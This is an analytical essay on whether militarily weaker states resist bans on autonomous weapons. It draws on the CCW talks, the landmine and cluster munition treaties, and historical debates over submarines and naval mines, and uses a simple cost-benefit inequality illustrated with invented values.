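# Why militarily weaker states may resist bans on autonomous weapons

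## What is the claim, and which weapons and treaties does it concern?

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, and campaigners against them prefer "killer robots". Diplomats have discussed limits on them in Geneva since 2014 and have produced a shared description of the weapons, but no treaty. Two earlier treaties offer evidence on how governments react when others try to outlaw a whole type of conventional weapon. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outlawed anti-personnel landmines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 outlawed most weapons that scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area.

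Those cases suggest a three-step claim about militarily weaker states. First, some weapons narrow the gap with a stronger opponent at a price the weaker side can afford. A weapon's equalizing value is how much it narrows that gap for the money. Second, states that relied on such weapons stayed out of the bans on them. Third, autonomous weapons also have equalizing value, so the same states will resist limits on them.

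The claim is a hypothesis with a fair chance of being wrong. Weak states may sign a ban even on a weapon that helps them. Most poor and lightly armed states joined the two older treaties, and many of them now ask for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Even if the history is right, the comparison with older weapons may fail, because autonomous weapons may turn out to favour whoever has more money and more factories. Testing the claim requires defining which weapons it covers, whom a "weaker" state is weaker than, and what counts as resisting.

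### What the two older bans prohibit

The Mine Ban Treaty bans its parties, the states that have ratified or acceded to it, from using, stockpiling, producing or transferring anti-personnel mines. A party must destroy its stockpile within four years and clear its minefields within ten, though it can ask the other parties for more time on clearance. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode when a person touches it or comes near, so it does not cover mines designed for vehicles or charges that a soldier watches over and fires by hand. A party that fears a tank invasion may therefore still lay anti-tank mines, but it cannot protect them with the small mines that stop enemy soldiers from walking up and removing them.

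The Convention on Cluster Munitions has much the same structure, giving states eight years to destroy stockpiles and ten to clear contaminated land. Its exemption is more relevant to autonomy. The ban does not cover a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, detects and engages a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. States in 2008 were worried about bombs that land anywhere and lie unexploded for years, so they treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a reason to exempt the weapon.

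Neither treaty permits reservations, the formal exceptions that states attach to many treaties when they join. A government that wants to keep a few mines for one stretch of border therefore cannot join.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. It has a general treaty and a set of protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to accept but must accept at least two. In 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons. A formal Group of Governmental Experts later took over the work.

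By long practice, the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus rather than by vote. The chair asks whether any party objects, and one objection stops the decision. A state that dislikes a text but does not want to be blamed for blocking it therefore has considerable room to bargain for deletions and then let the rest pass. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of that December, included the condition that nothing had consensus until everything did, so every delegation could veto any paragraph until the final evening.

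If the CCW's parties cannot agree on a ban, states can still negotiate one outside the convention. In 1996 the parties tightened their rules on landmines without banning them, and Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban separately. Norway did the same for cluster munitions a decade later. A treaty made this way does not need the consent of every CCW party, but it binds only the states that join, and a state that could have blocked it in the CCW can stay out.

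Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now face a similar choice. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties to the CCW could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban at their November 2026 review conference. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

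### What counts as an autonomous weapon

On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted by consensus a report that describes lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the report a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. Aurel Sari analyses the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Paragraph 25 of the report covers one or more weapons, together with other components, that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

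The word "capable" greatly affects which weapons the description covers. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the closing session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the description covers what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered wording about purpose and primary function but had not adopted it. On the chair's reading, a drone that can attack by itself seems to count even if its crew always approve the strike. An interceptor that can only knock down uncrewed drones seems to be excluded because it doesn't kill anyone.

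The chair also explained that the description applies only if the weapon itself selects the target. If soldiers pick out a particular tank column and fire a missile that steers itself there, they have chosen the target, so the missile is not an autonomous weapon in this sense. If they instead send up a drone set to hit any armoured vehicle it recognises, they have chosen only a category and the drone selects the vehicle, so the description applies. In the UN transcript of 31 August, a delegate mentions the concern that leaving out "fire-and-forget" weapons, which guide themselves after launch, would make the description too narrow.

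Sari worries that the description may be too broad. Earlier drafts required the parts of the system to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. The chair told delegates that the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this because in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one strike to the next. Ordinary cameras and software could then count as parts of a weapon system. If a treaty adopted this broad reading, it would cover more of states' equipment and give them more reason to object.

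AI-enabled weapons are a much larger group than autonomous weapons. The term covers any weapon or targeting system that uses AI, including those where a human approves each attack. Software that scans drone footage and suggests targets to an officer is AI-enabled, but it is not autonomous as long as it cannot launch a weapon. Governments mostly discuss the two subjects separately. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2025) treats AI in the military domain as a complementary discussion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to align the two. The separation matters for the claim about weaker states because a government could accept strict limits on autonomous weapons and still keep most of the help that AI gives its gunners and drone pilots.

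Some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, puts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among the defensive systems that work without a human once somebody has set them. This classification gives very little support to the comparison between the old bans and the new talks. A mine and a target-seeking drone may both act without an operator, but the drone may not help a weaker army as much as the mine does, or for as little money.

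### The two-tier approach

The leading proposal is a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Nobody with much influence in Geneva is proposing to ban every weapon that fits paragraph 25. The General Assembly resolution notes that the UN Secretary-General has called for a binding treaty on the two-tier model. According to the transcript of the September talks, UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Swiss delegate described the approach as clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulation of others.

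States disagree about what belongs in each tier. In the mildest version, the prohibited tier holds only weapons that nobody could use lawfully under existing law, so it places no new limits on a law-abiding government. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, goes much further and asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and not a house or bridge that soldiers are using (ICRC, 2026).

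The text adopted in September is relatively mild and, as the French delegate pointed out, not binding. It affirms that the laws of war apply, calls for human judgment and control, and lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

This design makes the older bans an imperfect guide to which states would resist. A state that wanted mines had to reject the whole Mine Ban Treaty. Under a two-tier treaty, the same state's cheap anti-tank drones might fall in the restricted tier, where it could keep them on conditions, while the prohibited tier covered weapons it never planned to buy. Whether it resisted would then depend on the conditions.

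### Weaker than whom?

"Weaker" has two meanings that are easily confused. A state may be weak in absolute terms, with small armed forces and a small military budget by world standards, or it may have less military power than a particular rival that threatens it, whatever its rank in the world.

Malawi and Pakistan show the difference between being weak in absolute terms and being weaker than a rival. Malawi has a small army, little money for weapons, no rival, and no neighbour that looks likely to invade. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and one of the world's larger armies, but its generals plan for war with India, which has roughly six times the population and spends several times as much on its forces. Malawi therefore counts as a weaker state only in the absolute sense, and Pakistan only in the relative sense. Some states are weak in both senses. Armenia has small forces and in 2020 lost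 a war to a better-armed Azerbaijan, so its choices cannot help much in deciding which kind of weakness matters.

The idea that cheap weapons hold off a stronger enemy seems to depend on a state having a particular rival, since a state that expects no invasion gains little from a minefield. But if "weaker" means weaker than a particular rival, almost any government can claim to qualify. Russia has less conventional power than the NATO countries combined, so Russian diplomats could describe their country as the weaker side. If an analyst picks the rival after seeing how a state voted, no vote can disprove the claim. The analyst has to identify the rival from evidence independent of the vote, such as a recent war or an active territorial dispute. Even on a generous reading, the United States has no stronger rival, so its opposition to a negotiating mandate needs some other explanation.

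### What counts as resistance

The mildest form of resistance is to vote against a General Assembly resolution or abstain. Every UN member can vote, so the results reflect a wide range of governments' opinions. But the resolutions are not binding, so the votes are a poor measure of what a government would give up. Abstentions are hard to interpret because a state may object to the content or may think the CCW is the proper place for the subject.

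Blocking consensus has far more effect, but only the CCW's parties can do it, and many small and poor states have never joined the CCW. A block also hides how many governments object, because once one or two have done so, the others can keep quiet. Threatening to block has some of the same effect. In the UN's transcript of the September preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. Türkiye let the report through, but its delegate stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to obligations each state already has, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

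Once a treaty exists, a state can stay out of it or join years later. Either choice is hard to interpret when the state is poor, because ratification takes lawyers and parliamentary time, and a small foreign ministry may leave a treaty unsigned for a decade without objecting to it. Leaving is easier to interpret, because the government had accepted the treaty's obligations and then changed its mind, as several states bordering Russia have done with the Mine Ban Treaty. A state can also use the weapon anyway, either in breach of a treaty it has joined or, as an outsider, against what most other states now consider acceptable. Or it may refuse to sign but still stop using the weapon.

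### What the claim predicts

If absolute weakness is what matters, small and poor states should be the ones that stay out of the older bans, or that join later than slow ratification alone would explain. Support for a treaty should rise with military spending. In the talks on autonomous weapons, objections to a binding treaty should come mainly from states with small budgets, and rich states should readily accept one. Large numbers of poor states inside the bans would be strong evidence against this version of the claim, and so would objectors that were mostly major powers, the few states with global military reach.

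If the claim is instead about being weaker than a rival, resistance should cluster among states that face a stronger enemy, whether they are large or small, and states without such an enemy should join a ban even when they are poor. Resistance should also change with the threat. A state whose neighbour becomes more dangerous should lose interest in a ban, or leave it, even if its own army has not changed, and a peace settlement should have the opposite effect. If many threatened states joined early and stayed in, that would be evidence against this version of the claim.

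For autonomous weapons, the relative version of the claim has a further condition. A threatened state has a reason to resist a ban only if it can make or buy the weapon and expects to gain more from it than its rival will. If it expects the rival to gain more, the same fear of a stronger enemy gives it a reason to want the ban. So a weaker state that campaigns for a treaty does not refute the claim if evidence from before the vote shows that its government expected the rival to gain more. Under a two-tier treaty, the claim implies that such a state will oppose rules that affect its own cheap drones but accept, or even push for, a prohibition on systems that only its rival can afford.

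## Why might a weaker state refuse to give up a cheap weapon?

A government that fears invasion has good reason to keep any weapon that might stop the invaders. Realists, who explain what states do mainly by their need for security, think this reason nearly always outweighs any other. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that the more two states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. He called this the arms control paradox. Risse (2022), in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, summarises it as the claim that states can agree on limits only when they don't need them. NIPP (2026), an American think tank that builds on Gray's work, still defends the argument, writing that hostile governments arm to serve their political goals and use arms control to gain an advantage over the United States.

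Robert Jervis, another realist, was a little more hopeful. He described a security dilemma, in which each state arms to protect itself and so makes its neighbour less safe, even though both would be better off with limits on arms. In Risse's account, Jervis thought agreement was more likely when defending is easier than attacking and when governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Gray thought neither condition would help, because threatened states would refuse limits anyway.

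Both arguments also imply that a strong state should refuse if it feels threatened. Explaining why weaker states in particular might refuse requires the further assumption, which is often plausible, that a cheap weapon is worth more to a side that cannot afford tanks and aircraft.

Charles Glaser responds to the paradox by arguing that a ban also binds the rival. A state that fears its neighbour's weapons may gain more from limiting them than it loses by limiting its own. Risse extends this argument, saying that a threat increases both the drawbacks and the benefits of arms control, so the threat alone does not determine whether a government supports it. South Korea, for example, supports arms control aimed at North Korea while modernising its own forces. Iran has campaigned for nuclear disarmament because of Israel's weapons while exploring a nuclear option itself. *The Future of Nuclear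 Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, adds that pursuing restraint can improve relations between rivals, which would make the weapons less necessary later.

### A rule for accepting or refusing

A short inequality captures both sides of this argument. A state accepts a ban if

qH + R > V

V is the weapon's value to the state beyond that of any legal substitute. If a legal weapon would do the same job for the same money, V is zero, however useful the banned weapon is. H is the harm the state would suffer from its rival's use of the weapon, and q is the chance that the ban changes the rival's conduct. R covers reputation, foreign aid and the goodwill of allies, minus the costs of complying, such as destroying stockpiles.

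Gray and Glaser disagree mainly about q, the chance that a ban restrains the rival. If enemies never keep agreements, q is close to zero and the term qH disappears, so a threatened state compares a large V with R alone. If a ban has a fair chance of restraining the rival, the threat raises both V and H, and the state might either accept or refuse the ban.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how the rule works and do not measure any real state.

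| State | V | H | q | R | qH + R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: no hostile neighbour | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Accepts |
| Exposed: a stronger rival outside the treaty | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Refuses |
| Outclassed: a stronger rival that leads in the technology and that the ban would bind | 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | Accepts |
| Major power | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 | Refuses |

The safe state would accept the ban even if nobody else changed their behaviour, because the goodwill alone is worth more to it than the weapon. The exposed state and the outclassed state both face a stronger enemy, but only the outclassed state accepts. The exposed state would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that the ban would restrain its rival, while the outclassed state needs only a little more than a one in eight chance. The major power would refuse even if it were certain that its rival would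 comply, since it would then gain 3 and lose 4.

So two governments can refuse the same treaty for different reasons. One might sign if its enemy did, while the other wants the weapon whatever its enemy does. A refusal alone does not show which kind of government made it, or whether that government is weak. A weak state will not necessarily refuse, either, as the example of the outclassed state shows.

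Where a ban is negotiated also affects q. The CCW works by consensus, so one government's answer may decide whether any rule binds its rival, whereas a treaty negotiated elsewhere goes ahead without the states that object. If the rival is going to join anyway, a small state benefits whether or not it signs, so it has only R to weigh against V. In the table, the outclassed state would then compare 2 with 3 and stay out. It might well urge everyone else to join, which would look hypocritical but follow from the same reasoning. When the rival is a major power, q may also be low because, as Risse argues, such powers can shape a treaty's text to leave themselves largely unrestricted.

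Under this rule, a state may also change its decision even if it has not become weaker. Suppose the exposed state joined in a quiet decade, when V was 1.5 and joining earned it 2 in goodwill. Joining made sense even though its rival stayed outside. If the rival then masses troops on the border and V rises to 6, the state leaves. Breaking a promise probably damages a reputation more than never making one, so a member might stay at values of V that would keep an outsider from joining. If the state would lose 4 by leaving, for example, it would stay until V passed 4.

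### Submarines and mines at The Hague

Governments argued about cheap weapons and weak states long before landmines became a humanitarian cause. In 1899 Russia called a peace conference at The Hague and proposed banning submarines, then new and barely tried. Mallison, in *Claims Concerning Lawful Combatants*, suspects that Russia acted at least partly because other states were ahead of it in military technology. If so, Russia was roughly in the position of the outclassed state in the table.

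The Dutch delegate opposed banning the submarine, calling it "the weapon of the weak", and Sweden-Norway agreed. France described the submarine as defensive. Siam's delegate had instructions to favour humanitarian proposals but thought the conference should consider how small nations would defend themselves.

The vote did not divide weak states from strong ones. Denmark, Portugal, the Netherlands, the Ottoman Empire and the United States voted against a ban. Belgium, Greece, Persia, Bulgaria and Siam voted for one, with reservations. Russia, which had proposed the ban, abstained. Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and Romania would accept a ban only if everyone did. In terms of the rule, these five governments wanted q close to one before they gave anything up. John Hay, the American Secretary of State, had doubted that q could be that high. He warned his delegates that one powerful dissenter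 might make an agreement worthless, and he saw no clear reason to restrain American inventors who might devise new means of defence.

By the next Hague conference, in 1907, most of the major navies had submarines, and the delegates argued about naval mines instead. The Russo-Japanese War had shown what mines could do in April 1904, when two first-class Russian battleships struck Japanese mines off Port Arthur and one sank. Mines also drifted and killed people who had no part in the war. In May 1907, a member of the House of Commons asked the government to press for limiting mines to territorial waters because of the danger to neutral ships (Hansard, 1907).

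Britain, which had the strongest navy, proposed restricting anchored mines and abolishing floating ones. Press' *The Peace Conference* (1907) reported that China supported the proposal because mines had killed hundreds of Chinese fishermen and sailors during the war. China was weak, and its position follows from the rule. Other countries' mines had harmed it in a war it was not fighting, so H was large, and it had no obvious plan that depended on laying its own.

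Otago Daily Times' *The Peace Convention* (1907) listed Germany, Russia, France and possibly the United States as refusing precautions that Britain and Japan considered imperative. Germany and France had weaker navies than Britain, so the relative version of the claim fits them fairly well. It fits Japan less well. Japan had just used mines to great effect against a larger empire but still sided with Britain, perhaps because an island country dependent on shipping also had much to fear from them. Russia is harder to place, since The Spectator (1907) reported later that month that Russia and Japan both wanted to prohibit floating mines entirely. Russia may have opposed the limits on anchored mines and accepted the others. The telegrams report positions but very few reasons, so these motives are guesses.

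The chief German delegate, Baron Marschall, said that Germany would use such mines only in case of "imperative necessity". That exception would have covered the situation in which a mine is most useful. The committee rejected Britain's stronger proposals (*The Hague Convention*, Nelson Evening Mail, 1907), and the conference adopted a compromise in October. According to the text published by the US State Department, the compromise forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also forbids anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose. *Submarine Mines*, a press telegram from the final session, reported that several powers had attached reservations exempting them from the most important provisions. The British delegate, Sir Ernest Satow, refused to treat the result as final.

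*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a modern study of the convention, concludes that the treaty has never been strictly applicable in any war since, but has influenced the customary law on sea mines. A government that expected little from the treaty itself in 1907 would have been right, though it might have missed this slower effect.

### Britain against the submarine, 1921–22

At the Washington Conference, where the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met to limit their navies, Britain tried to persuade the others to give up a cheap weapon, the submarine. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed cutting battleships and allowing the United States and Britain 90,000 tons of submarines each and Japan 54,000. On 22 December 1921 Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the British navy, asked the conference to abolish submarines.

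Lee's speech dealt with nearly every term in the inequality. He denied that the submarine was worth much to a weaker navy. Germany had used 375 of them in the First World War and lost 203, and they had failed to stop millions of troops from crossing the sea. Their real success was against merchant ships: they sank more than 12 million tons of shipping and killed 20,000 noncombatants. According to the official summary printed in the Evening Post's *Case for Abolition* (1921), he then argued that a country without command of the surface had the most to fear from submarines, and so the most to gain from a ban. This is close to what Glaser would argue seventy years later. Lee also tried to raise his listeners' estimate of q. He said Britain would scrap its whole fleet of 100 submarines if the other powers did the same, and he thought the powers could easily find ways to punish any outsider that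 went on building.

Lee's own figures weakened his case. Britain had kept an average of at least 3,000 surface craft at work against German submarines, though no more than nine or ten submarines operated on the Atlantic approaches at one time. Lee was complaining about the expense, but a navy that could not match Britain's battleships might see an excellent bargain. He conceded that submarine war was cheap for the attacker and argued that cheap wars would be more frequent.

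France refused to give up the submarine. Its naval spokesman, Admiral de Bon, called it "especially the weapon of nations not having a large navy" and stressed that it cost far less than a battleship. He condemned Germany's methods but held that submarines could fight lawfully and still do damage. He wanted at least 90,000 tons of submarines, because repairs and maintenance would leave only fifteen or twenty of ninety vessels ready to act together.

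Douglas reports in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* that Albert Sarraut, also of the French delegation, argued that submarines were an excellent means of preserving French independence, especially given the sacrifices the conference had asked France to make in battleships. France had wanted a battleship ratio of 3.5, against 5 for Britain, but had accepted 1.67. Because V counts only what a weapon offers beyond its substitutes, limiting the substitutes makes it larger. Hughes and the British had therefore increased what France would lose by giving up submarines when they won the battleship agreement first.

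Arthur Balfour, representing Britain, asked the French whom their submarines were meant to fight. The Treaty of Versailles had already forbidden Germany to own any, so a general ban would have given France no further protection from its most likely enemy. Balfour argued that if Germany rebuilt its submarines anyway, French submarines would be useless against them and France would again depend on the British navy. He also said that a large submarine fleet on the coast nearest Britain would be a menace to it. If the French did have Britain in mind, a ban would have removed their best weapon against it and left the British surface fleet in place. In either case, qH was small for France and V was large.

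France seems to fit the pattern of a weaker state keeping its equalizer, the submarine, though it was weaker only at sea. On land it had a great army, which it had refused to discuss reducing. But other delegations also opposed abolishing submarines, so it is hard to infer weakness from refusal. Italy said it needed them to protect its sea routes and doubted that five navies could settle a question that concerned so many others. Japan called them a relatively inexpensive defence for an island nation. The United States, which was then building the world's largest navy, opposed abolition too. Hughes read out a report from his delegation's advisory committee, which said submarines would help hold distant American possessions. According to the *Case for Abolition* summary, the report also called them an instrument for weak naval powers and added that America was weak in cruisers.

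The conference failed to agree on abolishing submarines or limiting their total tonnage. All five powers then approved a treaty that restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships and made offenders liable to trial as if for piracy. France later declined to ratify it, so even this milder measure never took effect.

The debate also shows why Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is hard to apply. At the London naval conference of 1930, Britain again proposed abolishing submarines and called them primarily offensive, while France called them the defensive weapon of smaller navies. Submarines had both uses. Mallison quotes a British naval writer, Richmond, who dismissed the effort to classify them as "nothing more than special pleading".

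### Where the rule can mislead

In 1921, American navy officials put very different figures on V, though they served the same country and faced the same possible enemies. The inequality leaves out such disagreement because it treats a government as one person with one set of values. Captain Schofield drafted a proposal to destroy every submarine, arguing that abolition would leave the relative strength of navies much the same and that more submarines would mean expensive defences against them. Captain Bemis, of the navy's submarine section, thought agreeing to abolition would be "a criminal mistake" in the Pacific. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, agreed with Bemis and expected submarines to be most useful against Britain and Japan.

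The American position depended on which of these views prevailed. Douglas notes that the United States had taken the opposite side at the Paris Peace Conference three years earlier. By 1927 it favoured abolition again, and in 1930 Secretary of State Henry Stimson supported the British proposal because navies would be strongly tempted to abuse the weapon. American geography had not changed, and American naval power did not fall and rise with these decisions. The rule can describe each decision, but predicting the reversals would have required separate evidence about who was winning the argument in Washington.

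V and H are also hard to observe, so an analyst can choose values for them after the fact as easily as a rival can. Public speeches are weak evidence. Lee insisted that Britain had "no unworthy or selfish motives", although submarines had nearly defeated Britain in the war. Military plans, purchases and private memoranda from before a decision are better evidence. Offers to join if a named rival joins are better still, because they can show that a government's answer depends on q. But a government may make such an offer because it expects the rival to refuse.

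Moral objections do not fit this rule well. Some officials may think a weapon is simply wrong, as Siam's instructions in 1899 suggest, and would give it up even at a loss. One can add their conviction to R, but it may persist even when the threat rises enough to outweigh aid or reputation.

Finally, the rule assumes that a government must either accept a ban as written or reject it. At The Hague in 1907 governments could sign with reservations, so they could keep most of V and still claim some of R. At Washington they could accept limits on one kind of ship in exchange for freedom in another. The inequality therefore fits the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which forbid reservations, better than bargaining in the CCW.

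## Which states stayed outside the landmine and cluster munition bans, and why?

In November 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had 166 parties and 31 states were outside it, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition of charities that pressed for the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left. Lebanon joined in May 2026 as the 162nd party, according to a post by Brigadier General Ziad Rizkallah of the Lebanese Army. That puts 35 states outside the treaty, including 30 that never joined and the five that left.

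Fewer states have accepted the Convention on Cluster Munitions than the landmine ban. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the yearly report on the convention, lists 112 parties and 12 states that have signed but not ratified. Lithuania is the only party to have left.

### Most small armies are inside

About twenty members of the United Nations have no standing army, among them Costa Rica, Iceland, Panama, Samoa and Tuvalu. All of them belong to the Mine Ban Treaty except Micronesia, a group of Pacific islands that relies on the United States for its defence. All 49 states of sub-Saharan Africa were parties in 2025, as was every state in the Americas except Cuba and the United States.

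Many militarily weaker states joined the Mine Ban Treaty early. On 3 December 1997, 122 countries signed it, and 44 had ratified it by the time it took effect in March 1999. Others were very slow to ratify, such as the Marshall Islands, which signed in 1997 and ratified in March 2025. The country has no army, so wanting mines cannot explain the delay.

Ten of the 30 states that never joined the mine ban have small forces and small budgets by world standards: Armenia, Bahrain, Cuba, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Libya, Micronesia, Mongolia and Syria. Nepal is a doubtful eleventh because it has a large army but very little money. Several dozen equally weak states did join, so the membership list gives little support to the claim that states resist bans because they are weak in absolute terms. If anything, the militarily weakest states were the most willing to give up mines.

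### Sorting the outsiders

For the relative version, a workable test is to count a state as having a stronger rival if it has a live territorial dispute with a better-armed state or has fought such a state since 1990. The table applies this test to the 35 outsiders. Its last two columns use the landmine campaign's records of which states have ever made mines and which abstained year after year on the General Assembly's resolution supporting the treaty.

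| Group | States | Number | Have made mines | Steady abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers | China, Russia, United States | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Clearly weaker than a rival | Armenia, Cuba, Georgia, India, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria, Vietnam | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Has a rival, but which side is weaker is arguable | Azerbaijan, Israel, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 6 | 2 | 2 |
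| No stronger rival on this test | Bahrain, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Libya, Micronesia, Mongolia, Myanmar, Nepal, Singapore, Uzbekistan | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Left in 2025–26 | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. South Korea is far richer than North Korea and has an American alliance, but North Korea has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. Azerbaijan beat Armenia in 2020 but had lost their previous war, which ended three years before the landmine treaty opened for signature. India counts as weaker because of China, but it is stronger than Pakistan. Bahrain has good reason to worry about Iran but no active territorial dispute with it.

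Nine of the 30 states that never joined are clearly the weaker side in a dispute, and a looser reading could raise the count to about 13. Twelve have no stronger rival on this test, so non-membership alone is weak evidence that a state wants these weapons to offset a stronger rival.

Consistent abstention on the annual UN resolution supporting the landmine treaty is a better sign of objection than staying outside the treaty, because a government that stays outside but votes for the resolution every year probably has no strong objection. In December 2024, 173 states voted for the resolution, Russia voted against and 14 abstained. Only 160 UN members were parties then, so at least 13 non-parties must have voted in favour. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines lists 13 states that have never joined and have abstained consistently since 1997, though Russia switched to voting against in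 2023 or 2024. Seven of the 13 are among the nine non-parties that are clearly weaker than a rival, and only two are among the 12 with no stronger rival. Armenia and Georgia are the two weaker states not on the list.

### What the governments say

Of the seven states outside the treaty that explained their votes in 2024, Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea repeated their older position that they support its humanitarian aims but cannot join because of their particular security needs. Egypt and Iran also objected that states had negotiated the treaty outside the United Nations. Vietnam abstained and gave no explanation.

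The six explanations are compatible with the equalizing motive, but they are so alike that they are weak evidence for it. Cuba has had a hostile superpower ninety miles away for more than sixty years, while Egypt has been at peace with Israel since 1979. If both governments can give the same reason, it does not show how much either army needs mines. The complaint about the negotiations is also hard to assess. It may be sincere, since the Canadian initiative deliberately bypassed the states that would have blocked a ban, but a government that simply wanted to keep its mines could make the same complaint.

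Singapore voted for the resolution but defended staying outside the bans on broader grounds, which did not depend on facing a stronger enemy. It said that states have a sovereign right to acquire arms for legitimate self-defence, and that a blanket ban on landmines and cluster munitions might be counterproductive.

South Korea's refusal to join the Mine Ban Treaty also involves the United States. The two countries' forces plan to fight together on the Korean Peninsula, so Seoul cannot decide its position on mines entirely alone. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to help anyone do what the treaty forbids, except on the peninsula.

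### Japan's reversal

Japan is the best-documented case of a threatened government giving up a weapon it had called indispensable. *Why Japan Signed the Mine Ban Treaty* (Adachi 2005) recounts the Japan Defense Agency's argument that a country with a purely defensive doctrine needed mines to stop an invasion. About 7,000 of Japan's 18,649 kilometres of coast were sandy beaches where an enemy could land. The agency added that Japanese mines were not hurting anyone abroad, because Japan would lay them only on its own soil and had long refused to export them.

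From May 1996 until the autumn of 1997, the Japanese government supported a landmine ban in principle but insisted on keeping its own mines. In December 1996 it co-sponsored a UN resolution in favour of a ban, but its 1997 budget set aside 700 million yen (about $6.4 million) for new mines. The foreign minister, Yukihiko Ikeda, a former head of the Defense Agency, said the treaty would be useless without Russia and the United States. In terms of the inequality, he thought q, the chance that a ban would restrain Japan's rivals, was close to zero.

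The opposition came from outside the ministries. Yukihisa Fujita, who had worked for a refugee charity, entered parliament in October 1996 and collected 385 signatures from fellow members, including seven former prime ministers. Gen Nakatani, a former army officer who ran the ruling party's defence division, agreed to help lead the group. When Fujita handed over the petition, Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto asked the Defense Agency to show why Japan could not defend itself without mines, but he did not get a satisfactory answer.

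Japan followed the United States to the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. Neither government won support for its amendments, and the United States decided not to sign. By Ikeda's reasoning, Japan should have stayed out too. But Keizo Obuchi, who had just replaced him as foreign minister, said it made no sense for Japan to clear mines in Cambodia and reject the treaty. In October the Nobel committee gave the peace prize to the landmine campaign, and its chairman mentioned Japan by name.

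In return for accepting the ban, the Defense Agency then asked for 7,000 more soldiers, more surface-to-air missiles, 50 billion yen to develop alternative weapons and a five-year delay in signing. It settled for a budget for alternatives and a promise to consult the Americans. Adachi thinks it mattered that the agency's head, Fumio Kyuma, belonged to Obuchi's faction of the ruling party. Japan signed in December and ratified the following September, while China, Russia and the United States stayed outside the treaty.

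Japan's security had not improved during those months, but the government now valued mines less, and refusing the ban had become more damaging diplomatically. That September, one major-general said the gap in Japan's defences would be small and the goodwill from joining would more than make up for it. The agency's claim that mines were "indispensable" was probably never only about beaches. Adachi reports that officials feared a ban would spread to other weapons and bring budget cuts, and that some saw giving up mines as a rejection of the army itself. Officials in Pakistan or South Korea may have similar worries that would not appear in their UN statements.

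Two features of the case limit how far it applies to other states. Japan is an island with a strong navy and air force, so an invader would have had to get past both before reaching the mines. Its government also had to answer to voters and newspapers, unlike the governments of North Korea and Vietnam.

### Finland's accession

Finland shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and in 1997 was the only member of the European Union not to sign the landmine ban. The government planned to join in 2006 but postponed this to give the army time to find replacements. Finland joined in January 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines. This fits the idea that V, the value of a weapon beyond any legal substitute, falls as substitutes arrive. It also shows that a state can refuse a ban for fifteen years and then accept it even though its neighbours have not changed.

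In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Finnish Defence Forces still said they did not consider anti-personnel mines a critical and necessary capability. Finland nevertheless left the mine ban treaty in January 2026.

### Cluster munitions on NATO's eastern edge

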